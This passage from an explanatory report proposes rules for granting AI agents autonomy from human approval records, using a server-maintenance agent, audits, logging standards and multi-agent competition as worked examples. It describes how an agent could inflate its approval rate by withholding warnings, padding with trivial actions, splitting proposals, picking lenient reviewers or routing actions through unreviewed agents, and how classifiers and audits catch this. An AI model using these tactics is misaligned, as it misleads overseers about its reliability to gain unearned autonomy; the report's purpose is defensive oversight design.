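The requirement has not yet taken effect. An amending law delayed it from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. These uses include employment, education and access to essential services. AI systems built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules have until August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that restarts ordinary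 web servers may not.

Two draft standards, one international and one European, would explain how to comply. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither was final. According to VDE's summary, the international draft requires logs to cover errors, how the system handled them, and context such as times and user IDs. The summary doesn't mention rejected alternatives.

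The two drafts also have no section on withheld candidates. The contents list in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the German edition of the international draft, has headings for required and recommended information. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has sections on events that may indicate risks or substantial changes to a system. It also covers how to identify which events to log, so a developer could decide to include withheld candidates. But a company could probably meet both standards with a log that leaves them out.

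*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log an agent's reasoning, including "rejected plans". This advice is voluntary, and a list of rejected plans without propensities would not be enough for off-policy evaluation.

### Storage and privacy

For the server agent, storage costs almost nothing. If each candidate and its evidence take up 20 kilobytes, 1,000 candidates a month need 20 megabytes. Cursor's Tab, by contrast, handles 400 million requests a day, so logging five one-kilobyte candidates for each request would take two terabytes a day. Logging a random 1% of requests would cut that to 20 gigabytes and still leave four million requests a day to analyze.

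Generating alternatives can cost more than storing them. Athey and colleagues point out that asking a language model for a second response doubles the cost of using it. The company can limit the expense by generating alternatives for only a sample of requests. It can also generate them later in batches so that users don't have to wait.

The privacy risks are harder to reduce. Diagnostics can contain passwords and customers' data, and a counterfactual log also keeps ideas that the agent had good reason to drop. If an agent that checks expense claims considered reporting an employee for fraud but submitted nothing because the evidence was too weak, the log would still contain the accusation.

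VDE explains that the international draft doesn't require companies to keep all logs indefinitely and limits who may read, change or delete them. But a company that deletes entries too early couldn't link a decision to harm that appears months later. One compromise is to delete the diagnostics after a few weeks and keep the candidates, scores, propensities, decisions and outcomes for longer. Analysts could still use the inverse-propensity formula to test a new threshold on the stored scores, but not a new filter that reads the diagnostics.

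## Rewriting a rule that grants autonomy on approvals

The Cloud Security Alliance's rule for promoting a Junior agent requires four weeks with more than 95% of recommendations accepted. The server agent with 1,000 candidates passes at 98% if it submits only its 600 routine fixes, and fails at 79.8% if it submits everything. So the agent can meet this requirement by withholding its warnings about the backups. Once promoted, it may act alone only on "approved action types", so its autonomy can be limited by type, but the accuracy requirement still uses a single acceptance rate.

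The cap in AWS's scoring system has the same bias. The selective agent's 2% rejection rate caps its safety score at 98, while the agent that submits everything has a 20.2% rejection rate, which caps its score at 79.8. If both are perfect in every other respect, their overall scores are 99.6 and 95.96. The top tier requires 96, so the agent that submits everything narrowly misses it.

Some companies instead count consecutive approvals. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, calculate how many an agent needs before a company can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below a tolerable level ε:

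*N* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − ε), rounded up

That gives 29 approvals for a tolerance of 10%, 59 for 5%, 149 for 2% and 598 for 0.5%. The common requirement of ten clean approvals can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%.

In Taneja and Weber's system, one rejection resets the count to zero. If a company applied this rule to a single record of all the server agent's proposals, the selective agent would reach 59 approvals in a row after about 115 reviews on average. The agent that submits everything would need about three million reviews, or 250 years' worth. Taneja and Weber avoid this comparison by keeping a separate count for each resource and class of action. But they point out that the count measures failures while a person is reviewing, and promotion removes that person. They know of no way to solve this problem using the approval record alone.

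### The replacement

A better rule would let an agent act alone on a class of actions if it meets these conditions over four weeks, with no change to the agent's version:

1. **Approval:** the lower 95% confidence limit on the approval rate is above 95%, counting withheld candidates as well as submitted ones.
2. **Coverage:** the agent submits at least 80% of the value of all its candidates.
3. **Separate classes:** the company calculates approval and correctness for each class of risk.
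4. **Correctness:** independent experts check fresh holdout cases and can be 95% confident that no more than 5% of proposals are unsound.
5. **Scope:** the agent gets autonomy only in the classes it passed, and never for irreversible actions.

The 95% figure makes the old and new rules easy to compare, but little evidence supports it. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) notes that an article proposing a similar cutoff reports no measurement to support the number.

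Applying the rule to the server agent requires 173 extra reviews in the month. The administrator judges 40 forced proposals, made up of 20 contentious fixes and 20 warnings. An outside engineer checks the same 40 and a random 93 of the routine fixes. If the administrator spends 10 minutes on each forced proposal, and the engineer spends 20 minutes on each forced proposal and 5 on each routine fix, the audit takes about 28 hours. That is on top of the 10 hours a month the administrator already spends reviewing routine fixes.

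### Applying each clause

Counting withheld candidates removes the selective agent's advantage. Its estimated approval rate falls to 79.8%, with a lower limit of about 74%. The agent that submits everything has the same rate, but its lower limit is higher, at about 78%, because the administrator has judged all its candidates.

This count needs an exception for good filtering. Agent A withheld only duplicates and misdiagnoses, and including them would lower its rate to 58.8%. The company should leave out any withheld candidate that the outside engineer finds worthless. It should also count a proposal as approved only if the administrator approved it without changes. In an example from Jarmak, a reviewer corrects every database query before approving it, so the approval rate is 100% even though the agent would repeat a serious error if it acted alone.

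A coverage quota based on the number of proposals would encourage agents to pad their lists. The agent that withheld its warnings and added 2,900 trivial actions has 97.4% coverage by that measure, but only 64% by value, because the trivial actions add no value. The routine-only agent covers 21% of the value, and Agent A covers 100%. The engineer should estimate these values, since the agent could exaggerate the value of its own proposals. The candidate list should also include ideas from an independent source, to account for warnings the agent never writes down.

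The coverage requirement applies to all classes, even if the company is considering autonomy only for restarts. Once restarts run without approval, the administrator will probably look at the servers less often and be less likely to notice a problem the agent didn't report.

Separate classes also limit padding. Adding 5,067 trivial actions to a combined record would raise even the corrected approval rate from 79.8% to 95%, but if each class has its own record, those actions are evidence only that the agent can be trusted with trivial actions. The administrator approves 588 of 600 routine fixes, which gives a lower limit of 96.8%. Approval of the contentious fixes and warnings is far below 95%, so neither class qualifies. A company with many classes should require more confidence in each, because Taneja and Weber calculate that with 100 classes, about five could pass by chance.

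Suppose the engineer tests correctness and finds one unsound proposal among the 93 routine fixes. A sample of 93 with one error is just large enough to rule out an error rate above 5%. A sample of 59 with no errors would also be enough, but an agent with a true error rate of 1% would pass that test only 55% of the time, compared with 76% for a test that allows one error in 93.

The engineer might also find that 16 of the 20 warnings are sound, although the administrator approved only 6. The administrator would then have rejected at least 10 sound warnings, which is a problem with their judgment as well as the agent's filter.

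Each promotion decision needs new holdout cases, even if the agent never sees its scores. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes a proposer that knows only which of its earlier changes were promoted, yet still gets a useless change promoted on a reused test set.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, also recommend regular planted checks of the reviewers. Their promotion rule requires, among other things, that the correction rate be lower than it was three review periods earlier. An agent could meet that condition by no longer making the kinds of proposals that people used to correct.

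The last clause limits what the agent gains. As Jarmak points out, hundreds of successful restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace passwords. In Taneja and Weber's system, 13 of the 33 classes always require approval, including deployments, destructive commands and access to credentials.

| | Submits everything | Routine fixes only | Routine, contentious and trivial |
|---|---|---|---|
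| Approval rate under the old rule | 79.8% | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Old result | Fails | Passes | One trivial action short |
| Coverage by value | 100% | 21% | 64% |
| Lower limit on approval of routine fixes | 96.8% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Unsound routine fixes in holdout | 1 of 93 | 1 of 93 | 1 of 93 |
| New result | Acts alone on routine fixes | No promotion | No promotion |

The promotion should lapse when the agent changes. *Soei* (2026) proposes granting coding agents autonomy by type of task and withdrawing it automatically if later tests show a decline, for instance after a model upgrade. A company using a frequently updated agent, such as Cursor's Composer, would have to freeze one version for the trial. It would also need to keep checking a sample of actions after promotion, because the administrator would no longer be approving them.

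### What each audit detects

None of the three audits detects all five ways of inflating an approval rate. The table describes each audit as if a company used it on its own.

| Tactic | Forced proposals | Holdout review | Counterfactual log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Detects, if the agent wrote the candidate down | Partly detects, if the sample includes withheld candidates | Partly detects: lists what the agent withheld but not its worth |
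| Padding | Misses | Detects: experts can see that the actions are worthless | Partly detects: shows a rise in similar small actions |
| Splitting or bundling | Misses | Partly detects, if experts see the whole plan | Partly detects: groups proposals by fault |
| Choosing the reviewer or moment | Partly detects, if the program assigns reviewers at random | Detects approvals that a lenient reviewer shouldn't have given | Partly detects, if it records who decided and when |
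| Avoiding review | Misses | Partly detects, if the sample includes unreviewed actions | Detects, if it covers every tool call |

Forced proposals miss most of these tactics because they sample only what the agent withheld, while padding and splitting change what it submits.

Permissions can prevent some tactics without an audit. An agent that needs approval for an action might hand it to another agent that doesn't need approval. AWS prevents this by giving the action the lowest autonomy level of any agent in the chain.

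### Separating the generator from the filter

Running the filter as a separate program makes candidates easier to log. It also lets a company replace the filter without retraining the generator, the model that writes the candidates.

The filter should not rely on the generator's own account of its work. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier that checks actions receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and the tools' outputs. This makes it harder for the agent to talk the classifier into allowing an action. A filter for the server agent's proposals would need the diagnostics, but could get them directly from the monitoring system.

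Separating the generator from the filter won't help much if the company still rewards the generator for approvals, because the generator can learn to stop writing warnings. The company could instead reward it for results such as less downtime and use approvals only to train the filter.

The drawback is that a fall in downtime may take months to measure and have many causes, while approvals are quick and plentiful. Approval is also a reasonable reward when pleasing the user is most of the goal, as with autocomplete.

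### Using several proposers

A company could also have several agents compete on each fault, with the administrator picking one proposal. Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin (2023), in *Delegating to Multiple Agents*, prove that if the agents can see one another's options, whoever picks gets a proposal worth at least as much as the second-best agent's best option.

Suppose an agent can offer fixes worth 10 or 3 to the administrator and prefers the one worth 3. With no competition, it submits that one. If a rival can offer a fix worth 8, the agent has to submit the fix worth 10 to be sure of winning.

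This guarantee provides little protection if one agent is far better than its rivals. Competition can also fail if the agents can't see one another's options. When the options that agents like best are the worst for the gatekeeper, each may submit a bad option and accept a lower chance of winning.

Bechtel and Dughmi (2025) show in *Efficient Multi-Agent Delegated Search* that adding similar agents helps the gatekeeper mainly by giving her more options. The benefit remains even if every agent tries to give her the worst proposal that could still win.

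The earlier example of ten candidates with values between 0 and 100 shows why. With one agent, a threshold of 93.3 left the gatekeeper with nothing half the time. With ten such agents, at least one has a qualifying candidate 99.9% of the time, so her average rises from 48 to at least 93. A single agent with 100 candidates would give her the same guarantee without competition.

If one agent has all the good options, adding more agents doesn't help, and the gatekeeper may get only half the best achievable value. The full 2024 version by Bechtel and Dughmi also assumes that agents can't collude.

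AI agents may also overlook the same problems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company tend to make the same mistakes, and that more accurate models have more correlated errors even when they come from different companies. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs of models on true-or-false claims. With one method of reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

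Their formula helps explain why. If two models each make an error with probability *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is:

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose two agents each miss 30% of sound warnings. With a correlation of 0.36, both miss 16.6% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 14.5%, but halving each agent's miss rate instead reduces it to 6.8%. A company adding a second proposer should therefore care more about how well it finds warnings than about who developed it.

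### When the audits are worth their cost

The audit takes 28 hours, and letting the agent handle routine fixes on its own saves the administrator 10 hours a month. If the engineer keeps checking 20 routine actions a month, the company recovers that time in a little over three months. A company with a tenth as many routine fixes would save only an hour a month, so it would need more than two years even without further checks. It would probably do better to keep approving the fixes by hand.

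The clauses differ greatly in cost:

- **Separate classes and limited scope** need little more than better bookkeeping, so they are worthwhile whenever an agent may act without approval.
- **Coverage** needs a log of candidates and some estimates of their value. A simple count is cheap enough for any company that compares agents by approval rate, but a promotion decision justifies estimating value too.
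- **Approval across all candidates** needs the forced proposals. With the engineer's checks of those proposals, this takes 20 hours. It is worth doing if the agent could be withholding something costly, such as a warning about backups that won't restore.
- **Correctness** needs the 93 checks of routine fixes, which take just under 8 hours. Over 600 fixes a month, an agent with a 5% error rate makes 24 more mistakes than one with a 1% error rate. If each mistake costs more than about 20 minutes to repair, catching the worse agent before promotion repays the checks within a month.

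The full audit would rarely be worthwhile for autocomplete, because a bad suggestion usually wastes a few seconds and the programmer can see each edit before accepting it. Tracking how often suggestions appear, along with the acceptance rate, would reveal much of the filtering with almost no extra work.

At the other extreme, some failures are too rare and too serious for any practical audit to assess. Jarmak argues that if a company can't collect enough cases to detect such failures, the agent shouldn't get more autonomy, even with a perfect local record. The server agent could complete thousands of successful restarts and still need approval to delete a production database.
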